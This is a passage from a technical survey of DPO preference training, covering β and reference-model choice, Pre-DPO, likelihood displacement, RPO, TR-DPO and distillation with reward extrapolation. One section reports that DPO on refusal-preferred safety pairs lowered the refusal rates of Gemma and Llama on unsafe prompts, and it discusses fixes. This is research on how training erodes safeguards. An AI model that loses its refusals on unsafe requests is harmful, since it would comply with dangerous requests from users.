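The best β is at most 0.05 in every row, but in three of the seven rows it is at the edge of the range tried, so the true optimum may lie outside that range. Even on UltraFeedback alone, the best β varies from 0.005 to 0.04.

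Settings did not transfer well between datasets either. For the 8B and 14B models, Mahadik and colleagues found that the best of nine settings on Dolci was the worst on UltraFeedback, and vice versa. The content of the data may not be the only cause, because one pass through Dolci took 2,031 updates and one pass through UltraFeedback only 469, and each setting had a single training run. Settings also transferred unreliably between model sizes, as the ranking of the nine on chat benchmarks tended to reverse between the two smallest models and the three largest.

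DPO with a bad setting can produce a worse model than SFT alone. On the 4B model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84% of direct comparisons with the worst. The best setting was 176 points above the SFT model, and the worst was 119 points below it.

Validation loss was a poor way to choose settings. On a scale from 0 (the best setting in the grid) to 1 (the worst), the setting with the lowest validation loss scored 0.53 on average. One reason is that β is part of the loss, so losses at different values of β are not directly comparable. But even among runs with the same β, Mahadik and colleagues found that the agreement between loss and benchmark results ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive across sizes.

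Values of β also look much larger when the loss divides log-probabilities by answer length. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives β = 5 for a length-normalised DPO loss on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with the initial policy as the reference. For two answers of 500 tokens each, this is equivalent to an unnormalised β of 5/500 = 0.01, which is in line with the table above. The Olmo developers kept β fixed and searched over the learning rate and the amount of preference data, because performance rose up to a point that depended on the task and then fell. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared standard DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO for its 8B and 70B models, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall.

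### Using a stronger reference

If the reference limits how good the policy can get, a better reference might raise that limit. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references for the same two 7B policies: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, whose own win rate was 20.55%, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, whose own win rate was 34.40%. The table gives the win rate of each trained policy.

| Policy | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 | Best with its own SFT model as reference |
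|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral Instruct | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 | 16.25 |
| Mistral | Llama 3 | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 | 16.25 |
| Tulu 2 | Mistral Instruct | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate | 10.46 |
| Tulu 2 | Llama 3 | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 | 10.46 |

The Mistral policy gained four points from the Mistral reference, but Tulu 2 lost 2.6 points with it and ended below its score before DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the policy, for instance because both come from the same base model. They count Tulu 2 and Llama 3 as similar because both descend from Llama models.

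The evidence for this explanation is thin, because only two of the four combinations differ clearly from the policy's own reference. Llama 3 improved Tulu 2 by 0.7 points and lowered Mistral's best result by 0.9, and either difference could be noise. Llama 3 70B is also an odd example of a model similar to one built on Llama 2 7B, since it is ten times larger and uses a different tokenizer. Liu and colleagues did not measure similarity and say that the field needs tools for doing so. A fair test would compare several equally strong references at different measured distances from one policy.

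Another possible reading is that, with a large β, DPO may partly distil the reference into the policy. This is an inference from the formula, and they did not test it. A reward gap of 1 moves the optimal margin away from the reference margin by only 1 at β = 1, but by 100 at β = 0.01. A large β therefore leaves the policy almost where it began when the reference is the starting model. When the reference is a different model, a large β pulls the policy towards that model's judgements, and the preference labels add only a small correction.

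The results with the Mistral reference fit this reading well. The best policy scored 20.25%, just below the reference's 20.55%, and scores fell steadily as β decreased from 1 to 0.005. The results with the Llama 3 reference fit less well. Although that reference had a win rate of 34%, the Mistral policy gained very little of its ability, and did better at β = 0.01 than at any larger value. Margins on recorded pairs may be a poor way to distil ability from one model to another, especially when the models are unlike.

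Randomly swapping the preference labels would help to separate the explanations, because DPO at β = 1 would then train the policy only to match the reference's margins. If the Mistral policy still scored near 20%, the reference would be responsible for most of the gain. Either way, the practical benefit was small. The Mistral reference is the same size as the policy, so a developer who had it could have used it directly and got the same win rate.

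### Pre-DPO

Pan and colleagues build a better reference without bringing in another model. Their method, Pre-DPO, has three steps:

1. Train the initial policy on the preference data with DPO or SimPO.
2. Make the result the reference model, which they call the guiding reference.
3. Go back to the initial policy and train it on the same data using DPO with the guiding reference.

Because of the restart, the policy and the reference already differ at the first update, so pairs no longer all start with a weight of 0.5. Suppose the initial policy has a margin of 0 on two pairs, and the first round raised the first pair's margin to +40 and lowered the second's to −40. With β = 0.05, the second round starts with a weight of 0.88 on the first pair and 0.12 on the second. Training then concentrates on pairs that the first round learned. Pan and colleagues see this as an advantage because the remaining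 pairs may be too hard or may conflict with the rest of the data. However, a useful but difficult pair could lose weight, and a mislabelled pair that the first round memorised could gain it.

The table compares the first-round model with the Pre-DPO model that used it as a reference.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%): DPO → Pre-DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%): SimPO → Pre-DPO | Arena-Hard (%): DPO → Pre-DPO | Arena-Hard (%): SimPO → Pre-DPO |
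|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, after SFT | 10.5 → 12.5 | 13.1 → 18.1 | 10.6 → 11.9 | 11.7 → 14.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 → 39.3 | 33.8 → 35.0 | 30.6 → 34.7 | 28.1 → 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after SFT | 24.8 → 27.4 | 34.7 → 37.2 | 33.1 → 32.6 | 38.1 → 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 → 53.3 | 51.7 → 54.6 | 62.9 → 68.8 | 62.4 → 64.5 |

The average gain is about 2.5 points on each benchmark, and answers became only slightly longer, if at all. Most of the gains are modest for benchmarks of this size, but 15 of the 16 comparisons show one. The policy usually ended up better than its reference, so imitation of the reference cannot be the whole explanation here.

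Pre-DPO needs two training runs instead of one, plus a second search for β and the learning rate. To check whether the extra training alone explained its better results, Pan and colleagues matched the amount of training by running ordinary DPO for two epochs on the Llama models. Ordinary DPO scored 11.0% and 35.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.5% and 39.3% for Pre-DPO.

They also split UltraFeedback in half and trained Qwen2.5 3B with guides trained on either half. On the first half, a guide trained on the same pairs gave 13.9%, a guide trained on the other half gave 12.9%, and ordinary DPO gave 11.6%. On the second half, the results in the same order were 14.1%, 13.8% and 13.9%, so the guide made almost no difference.

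In theory, a second round should achieve little. If both rounds use DPO and reach their optimum for the same rewards, the final policy is the one that a single round on the original reference would reach with a smaller β, given by

1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂

For Qwen2.5 7B after SFT, the best values of β were 0.005 in the first round and 0.2 in the second, which combine to 0.0049, so the ideal policy is almost the same after one round as after two. If the 2.6-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is real, it must come from how a short training run approaches that optimum, which is consistent with the argument about weights. Liu and colleagues tried an early version of the same idea, using a DPO-trained copy of the Mistral model as the reference. This raised the win rate from 16.24% to 16.75% at β = 1, but the other four values of β gave lower scores than the copy itself.

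### Evidence from other model sizes

None of this work compares reference models for a large policy. The developers of the 32B Olmo 3 model used the initial policy as the reference and reported no alternatives, and Mahadik and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference at every size up to 14B.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, used larger references, but only with a small policy. They trained Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct on 5,000 preference pairs with each of seven references, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six of the seven worked about equally well, and almost always better than any mixture of all seven. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference matters little, and that the reference mainly serves as a check on grammatical coherence.

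The reference could have very little effect under Wu and Echarghaoui's loss. They used length-normalised DPO with β = 0.1, one fiftieth of the Olmo 3 value. Even if the reference preferred one answer by a full unit of log-probability per token, a very large difference, the starting weight would change only from 0.500 to 0.525. The one reference that did clearly worse, Phi-3 Medium, was also the most confident in its wrong rankings, so it would have had the largest effect on the weights. They did not tune β, and they measured only how well the policy ranked held-out pairs, not the answers it wrote.

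Developers who want a small model must also choose whether to apply DPO before or after distillation. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for applying it before. A distilled model tends to lose rare kinds of answer, and a reference that gives a good answer almost no probability makes that answer hard for the policy to recover. They first tested this on artificial data with eight clusters, where the larger model covered six and the distilled model three or four. They then repeated the comparison on SmolLM2, a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Preference training after distillation gave lower rewards and hit the target behaviour less precisely than preference training before it.

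However, the order of the two stages changes the starting policy as well as the reference, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, which contradicts Cha and Cho's further claim that it gives almost no gradient on pairs whose preferred answer is rare under the reference. The gradient fades only later, and more slowly when β is small.

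### A procedure for choosing

A sensible first run uses the SFT model as the reference, with β = 0.01 for standard DPO or about 5 for the length-normalised loss. The next step is to search over β and the learning rate together. For standard DPO with the SFT model as the reference, almost every β that has worked is between 0.003 and 0.1. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the range needs extending.

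Most of these runs can stop early. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4B model, the setting that led at that point also finished best, while the setting that was best for the 1.7B model finished worst. They recommend choosing a setting by its results on several chat benchmarks and separately checking whether training has damaged other abilities, such as mathematics.

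If the policy's answers quickly get longer, its text becomes repetitive or it scores below the SFT model, β is probably too small or the learning rate too high. If the implicit reward ranks most held-out pairs correctly but the policy's own ranking has barely improved, β is probably too large.

Another reference is worth trying only after this search. Pre-DPO is the safer option if the budget allows a second run, since it needs no outside model. An outside reference should come from the same family as the policy, and the search should then include larger values of β, up to 1 or even 10. If the trained policy does no better than the outside reference, the developer could start from that model instead.

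## Over-optimisation in DPO and updating the reference during training

DPO trains a policy to widen the margin between two answers, and the policy can do that while making both less likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference gives each answer in a pair a log-probability of −50. The table shows two policies that training might reach.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Implicit rewards | Reward gap | Loss |
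|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −50 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both answers fall | −60 | −90 | −1 and −4 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Preferred answer rises | −40 | −70 | +1 and −2 | 3 | 0.05 |

The preferred answer has become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely in the second row and 22,000 times more likely in the third. The loss is the same in both because it depends only on the gap.

Actual runs often resemble the second row. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked 100 pairs of chatbot answers while training GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million parameters). Over 1,000 passes through the data, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the preferred answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. DPO runs normally make only a few passes, but the pattern also appears in more typical training. In *ACPO*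 (2026), which trained models on images and text, the implicit reward of the preferred answers rose briefly under DPO, then declined after step 1,000.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss also falls. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

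### Where the lost probability goes

When the log-probability of a long preferred answer falls, the damage comes from token choices that the answer shares with many others. Losing the exact text matters little, because at a log-probability of −50 the policy would almost never generate it anyway. But if the answer has 100 tokens, a fall of 10 in its log-probability makes each token about 10% less likely on average, and other tokens gain the lost probability.

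To see which tokens gain probability, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, after a round of SFT. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and they repeated the experiment with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest average fall in the preferred token's probability during training.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
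|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

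The probability moved to harmless variants of the preferred token when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, much of it moved to tokens that meant the opposite of both.

A language model summarises the text so far as a vector h and scores each token by the inner product of h with that token's own vector. A DPO update moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction cancels what the two vectors have in common, and moving h along the remainder may raise a third token's score more than the preferred token's.

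For example, suppose the vector for "No" is (−1, 1), for "Never" (−2, 0) and for "Yes" (2, 0), where the first component stands for agreement. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Moving h by that amount leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 2 and raises "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they end at 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2, as intended, but "Yes" is now six times as likely as before.

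Safety training can create this situation. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct on unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. They sampled two answers to each prompt from the model itself and labelled refusals as preferred. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model ranked them. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, even though no training example favoured compliance over refusal. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell similarly.

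For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement from the model's hidden vectors. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over all positions in the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high score means that the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. When models were trained on separate groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the preferred answers lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

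Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. This means discarding at least 85% of the safety pairs, though computing the scores takes only one pass through the model.

Later work examines where else the lost probability goes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly every answer to the one that was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same concentration in Pythia 410M. This can make output repetitive even when no single answer is harmful. The problem remains open, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) seeks a remedy by replacing the KL divergence in DPO's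 derivation with other measures of distance.

### Quality rises and then falls

Displacement alone does not show that a model has become worse, so researchers usually look for over-optimisation by comparing a model's quality with its distance from the reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this method for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels and measured how the gold score changed as they optimised a policy against the second model.

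In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, SLiC and IPO. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a fixed target margin, so it penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

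As the KL divergence from the reference grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. With a weak hold on the reference, most runs of the 6.9B model did best after only 25% of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1B model moved furthest from its reference and over-optimised almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and at 6.9B it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for RLHF fitted the results well:

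win rate ≈ d · ( a − b · log d ), where d = √KL

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise followed by a fall is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

The peak did not show up in the training loss or in the accuracy of the implicit reward. For models of a given size, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had no visible relationship with the win rate. This is consistent with the β sweep described earlier, in which the policy that ranked the most pairs correctly wrote the worst answers.

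Preferred answers normally lose some probability during successful DPO, so a fall is not a simple warning sign either. If the developer has already fine-tuned the reference on those answers, they are approximately samples from the reference. Their average implicit reward is then about −β · KL(πref ‖ πθ), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy differs from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved at first as this average fell, and only later declined.

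They attribute the later decline to finite data, which many different policies can fit equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, the reference treats A and B equally, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is smallest when A and B have equal probability. A policy that gives them 0.5 each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.01 each and puts the remaining 0.98 on C, which no annotator saw. Real datasets leave out far more of the possible answers.

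*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum when every answer has some chance of appearing in a comparison and the preference probabilities are known. The missing comparisons therefore leave the model free to favour C. The network's architecture and the path of training could in principle still steer probability towards good unseen answers, but the loss does not require it.

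### How the implicit reward generalises

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how well the implicit reward generalises to unseen answers. They compared it with an explicit reward model, which applies a small output layer to the language model's hidden representation of the answer. Both used the same starting models, data and loss. The table gives the share of unseen pairs that each ranked correctly in two controlled experiments.

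| Test | Models | Explicit reward (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or disagreement, original wording | Four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 100 | 100 |
| The same answers, paraphrased | The same four models | 100 | 1.9 |
| Valid or invalid Hamiltonian cycles | Pythia 1B | 98.0 | 99.3 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the implicit reward systematically reversed the order of the paraphrases. An explicit reward depends on an answer's hidden representation, which largely reflects its meaning. An implicit reward rises when particular tokens become more probable, which can make other tokens with the same meaning less probable in the same place, as when learning to say "Yes" lowers the reward of "Sure".

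The third test compares recognising a good answer with producing one. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward identified valid routes almost perfectly, but the model never generated one. This is possible because the reward gap depends on a ratio of probabilities, which can grow while both probabilities stay tiny. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 between correct and incorrect answers need not raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of 22,000. If that total began at 10⁻²⁰, such an increase would still leave the model with practically no chance of writing a correct answer.

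The implicit reward was less consistently bad on more realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit ones on held-out chat answers and on versions of those answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not focus on, the implicit rewards were at least as accurate as the explicit ones. Implicit rewards therefore mainly struggle with changes in wording. This matters for DPO because a policy can express the same good answer in many ways that the dataset does not contain.

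### Adding a supervised loss

One remedy for displacement is to train directly on the preferred answers as well. The idea is about as old as DPO: SLiC-HF and RRHF, two methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, already combined a ranking loss with a supervised one. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, supplied a theoretical reason for it. Their method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), uses the loss

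loss = DPO loss − ηβ · log πθ(y⁺ | x)

where η sets the strength of the supervised term. The argument starts from caution about rewards that the data do not settle. Many reward functions fit a finite set of preferences, so RPO looks for the policy that does best under a pessimistic one. In the version that uses preferred answers as the baseline, the problem is

max over π, min over r: η · E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y⁺) − β · KL(π ‖ πref) ] + preference loss of r

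The answer y comes from the policy. The minimisation searches for a reward function that fits the preferences but gives the policy's answers little advantage over the preferred ones. A policy that relies on a high reward for an unseen answer does badly, because another reward function can fit the data equally well and give that answer a low reward.

Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, the maximum and minimum can be swapped. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the reweighted reference from DPO's derivation, and its expected reward minus the KL penalty equals β · log Z(x). Writing r(x, y⁺) as an implicit reward introduces the same term with the opposite sign. The two terms cancel, so the pessimistic reward reduces to the supervised loss, −β · log πθ(y⁺ | x), plus a constant from the reference.

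The accompanying theorem bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than any policy whose answers the data cover well. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons and holds even if the data do not cover bad answers. However, it contains the factor (1 + eᴿ)², where R is the largest possible reward, and this factor is about 445 when R = 3. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. It is therefore more useful as a justification for the form of the loss than as a prediction of how well a real network will perform.

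In a small example, there are three answers, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison ranks a above b. DPO's loss approaches its minimum as the probability of b goes to zero, whether the remaining probability all goes to a or is split equally between a and c. The extra supervised term selects the policy that always answers a. Changing β cannot do this, because for any single pair it changes only the size of the gradient, not its direction.

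The supervised term's effect during training depends on the pair's weight w. In the combined gradient, the push towards the preferred answer is proportional to w + η, and the push against the rejected answer is proportional to w. With η = 0.005, the value Liu and colleagues chose, the supervised term adds only 1% to the push towards the preferred answer at the start, when w = 0.5. It adds about 11% at a reward gap of 3 and matches DPO's push only when the gap reaches 5.3. Code that multiplies the supervised loss by 0.005 but omits the factor β makes the term 10 times stronger at β = 0.1 and 100 times stronger at β = 0.01.

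In experiments on two models with about 7 billion parameters, RPO kept the log-probability of preferred answers well above the level under DPO. The gains in quality were smaller:

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | DPO | 21.15 | 7.28 |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | RPO | 23.28 | 7.38 |
| Gemma 7B, after SFT | DPO | 15.36 | 7.69 |
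| Gemma 7B, after SFT | RPO | 15.51 | 7.92 |

On 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma, but either result could be due to chance. The supervised term seems more valuable as protection against severe displacement. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding a supervised loss prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering the data raised them further. However, adding a likelihood term to SimPO lowered its chat score on Llama 3, even though it helped with mathematics.

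### Moving the reference

The other remedy replaces the fixed reference with a recent copy of the policy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, call this trust region DPO, or TR-DPO, and give two versions. The soft update mixes the parameters of the policy into those of the reference after every training step:

θref ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θref

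The hard update copies the policy into the reference once every τ steps:

θref ← θ

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. In both versions, gradients flow only through the policy.

The motivation for updating the reference comes from the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. If z is the reward gap, the second derivative of −log σ(z) is σ(z) · σ(−z). As the gap grows from 0 to 3, this derivative falls from 0.25 to 0.045 and the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.047. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that if a run begins by lowering the probability of both answers, the flattening loss makes that hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference returns the gap to zero and restores both the gradient and the curvature.

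The argument is incomplete. In the opening example, a hard update changes the reference's log-probabilities from −50 and −50 to −60 and −90. The policy then receives a full-strength gradient to widen the margin beyond 30, but the loss does not require it to recover the 10 units that the preferred answer lost. A reset could help by restoring the training signal from pairs that DPO had nearly stopped using, much as HyPO keeps weight on wrongly ranked pairs, but it could also speed up the decline in the preferred answer's log-probability.

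Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested updating the reference on a tiny network with nine possible sequences and a single preference pair. Averaged over 100 runs, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the pair, while both versions of TR-DPO raised the preferred sequence. They then trained Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on dialogue and on Reddit summaries, with β = 0.05 and either a soft update (α = 0.6) or a hard update (τ = 512). GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each model with those from DPO. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in 8 of the 12 comparisons. Its best result at 6.9B was 49.4% wins against 41.0% losses, for summaries with the hard update. With the soft update, the same model won 40.0% and lost 47.8%.

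Some of these differences are probably noise. At the listed batch size of 128, one pass through the summarisation data takes about 573 steps, so with τ = 512 the reference changes only once, after the learning rate has fallen to about an eighth of its peak. A change that late can hardly account for an eight-point lead.

Llama 3 8B is a stronger test because τ = 32 allows 14 updates in one pass through UltraFeedback. The soft update uses α = 0.8 in both rows.

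| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%): DPO / soft / hard | Arena-Hard (%): DPO / soft / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 18.2 / 27.3 / 27.7 | 15.9 / 21.3 / 20.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 / 43.5 / 42.8 | 32.6 / 34.7 / 32.4 |

The DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues' paper. Yuan and colleagues reported a higher score of 24.3% for DPO from the SFT model, which would reduce the hard update's gain from 9.5 points to 3.4. The TR-DPO settings were also chosen by searching for the best score on AlpacaEval 2 itself. Starting from the SFT model, DPO and both versions of TR-DPO averaged between 71.1% and 71.3% on MixEval, a broad collection of knowledge and reasoning tasks.

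### Settings for α and the update interval

The best settings differed between the two groups of models. For Pythia 2.8B on dialogue, α between 0.5 and 0.7 and τ between 256 and 1,024 worked well. Updating every 64 steps was harmful: the model won 29.6% of comparisons against DPO and lost 51.0%. For Llama 3 8B, α = 0.8 and τ = 32 did best, and longer intervals steadily reduced the benefit. Training became unstable at α = 0.9 or when τ was below 16.

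Update intervals are easier to compare as fractions of the run. On dialogue, τ = 512 is about 40% of one pass and gives two updates, while τ = 32 on UltraFeedback is about 7%. A developer with a new dataset could tune the interval between these fractions, along with β, rather than copy a number of steps.

The soft settings are harder to interpret. With an update after every step and α = 0.6, the reference is 60% the current policy and 24% the previous one, so it trails the policy by less than a step on average. Even at α = 0.1 it trails by only about nine steps. Pair weights should therefore stay close to 0.5 whenever α is 0.1 or higher, and the results should be similar. Yet on Llama 3 the win rate rose from 17.2% at α = 0.1 to 27.3% at α = 0.8. The experiments may have used less frequent soft updates than the method's description implies, so the hard update is safer to reproduce.

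Updating added 3% to 4% to DPO's training time. It also rules out computing the reference's log-probabilities in advance.

### What limits the total drift

One objection to TR-DPO, correct in theory, is that a reference that follows the policy no longer anchors it to the original model. The formula for combining two rounds of DPO implies that n fully optimised stages at a given β are equivalent to one stage at β/n. Fifteen stages at β = 0.05 would match ordinary DPO at β = 0.0033, and with unlimited updates nothing would keep the policy close to the original model.

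A fixed reference constrains the policy less than it appears to, however. On a pair with a single consistent label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the reference only slows the policy down by reducing the pair's weight. Updating the reference removes this slowing effect. The length of training and the size of each update then limit how far the policy drifts, regardless of whether its answers are still improving. Gorbatovski and colleagues used one pass through the data, a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶ that decayed linearly, and a cap on the size of each gradient.

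The relevant test compares policies at the same KL divergence from the original SFT model. For this comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue with DPO and TR-DPO at several values of β. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. The methods scored about the same at small divergences. At larger ones, DPO's scores began to fall while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak.

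They also compared probabilities in two settings with about the same KL divergence, DPO at β = 0.01 and TR-DPO at β = 0.03. The formula predicts this match for the hard version, whose two updates divide the run into three stages. Both the preferred and the rejected answers kept higher probabilities under TR-DPO, which suggests that less probability had moved to answers outside the data. So the advantage does not come only from moving further, at least for one small model, one dataset and one AI judge. No comparable test exists for a large model.

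Moving the reference also did not make a small β safe. At β = 0.01, the model trained with soft updates (α = 0.6) began to repeat words. Such drift is hard to detect from the implicit reward in TR-DPO, because each update resets the reward to zero or near zero. A developer who uses a moving reference therefore needs to keep a copy of the original SFT model and measure the KL divergence from that copy throughout the run.

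## Choosing a reference when the teacher supplies the reward

Ordinary on-policy distillation needs no reference model, but *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang et al.) shows that any reference model can be written into the loss without changing the objective. The choice of reference matters only when the reward and the penalty have different weights. A developer then faces the same decision as in DPO, with an earlier checkpoint of the teacher as an additional candidate.

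### How the reference cancels

Subtracting log πref(y | x) from both terms of the on-policy distillation objective, E[ log πT(y | x) − log πθ(y | x) ], leaves the difference unchanged and gives

E[ log( πT(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) ] − KL(πθ ‖ πref)

This is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and log(πT / πref) as the reward. The reference appears once in the reward and once in the penalty, and the two terms cancel, so the reference can be any model that gives every answer nonzero probability, even one of a different size from both teacher and student.

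Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward by a factor λ, and call the result generalised on-policy distillation:

E[ λ · log( πT(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) ] − KL(πθ ‖ πref)

Here λ plays the role of 1/β. The argument that gave DPO's optimal policy also applies to this objective, and the optimum is

π⋆(y | x) = πT(y | x)^λ · πref(y | x)^(1−λ) / Z(x)

With λ = 0 the student stays at the reference, and with λ = 1 it copies the teacher. Values in between blend the two. Above 1, the exponent on the reference is negative, so the student moves past the teacher, away from the reference. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation.

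Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With λ = 2, each token's optimal probability is the teacher's probability squared, divided by the reference's probability, then rescaled so that the three add up to one.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One possible reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Optimum with that reference | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
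| Another possible reference | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Optimum with that reference | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The same teacher can produce quite different students, depending on the reference. When the reference gives A a probability of 0.40, the student gives A more probability than the teacher does. When the reference gives A 0.60, the same as the teacher, the extra probability goes to B, which the teacher rates higher than the reference does. At λ = 10 this second student would choose B 95% of the time, although the teacher chooses A twice as often as B. A large λ favours the token with the highest ratio of teacher probability to reference probability, which may be a token the teacher rarely produces.

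In training, each token's update has the weight

( log πT − log πθ ) + (λ − 1) · ( log πT − log πref )

The first bracket is the ordinary teacher advantage. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the reference gives it 0.10. Ordinary distillation stops raising the student's probability once it reaches 0.40. With λ = 1.25, the weight at that point is still 0.25 × log 4 = +0.35, so the probability keeps rising. Implementations again score each token separately, so the formula for the optimum holds for each next-token choice. Unless λ = 1, this is not quite the same as holding for whole answers.

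### What happens as λ rises

Yang and colleagues first studied the case where the teacher is a further-trained copy of the student. They took Qwen3 4B with its thinking mode switched off and trained one copy on mathematics and one on code with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They then distilled each copy back into the original model for 50 steps, using the original model as the reference, and tried seven values of λ from 0 to 1.5. The scores below are averages over four mathematics competitions and three coding benchmarks.

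| | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
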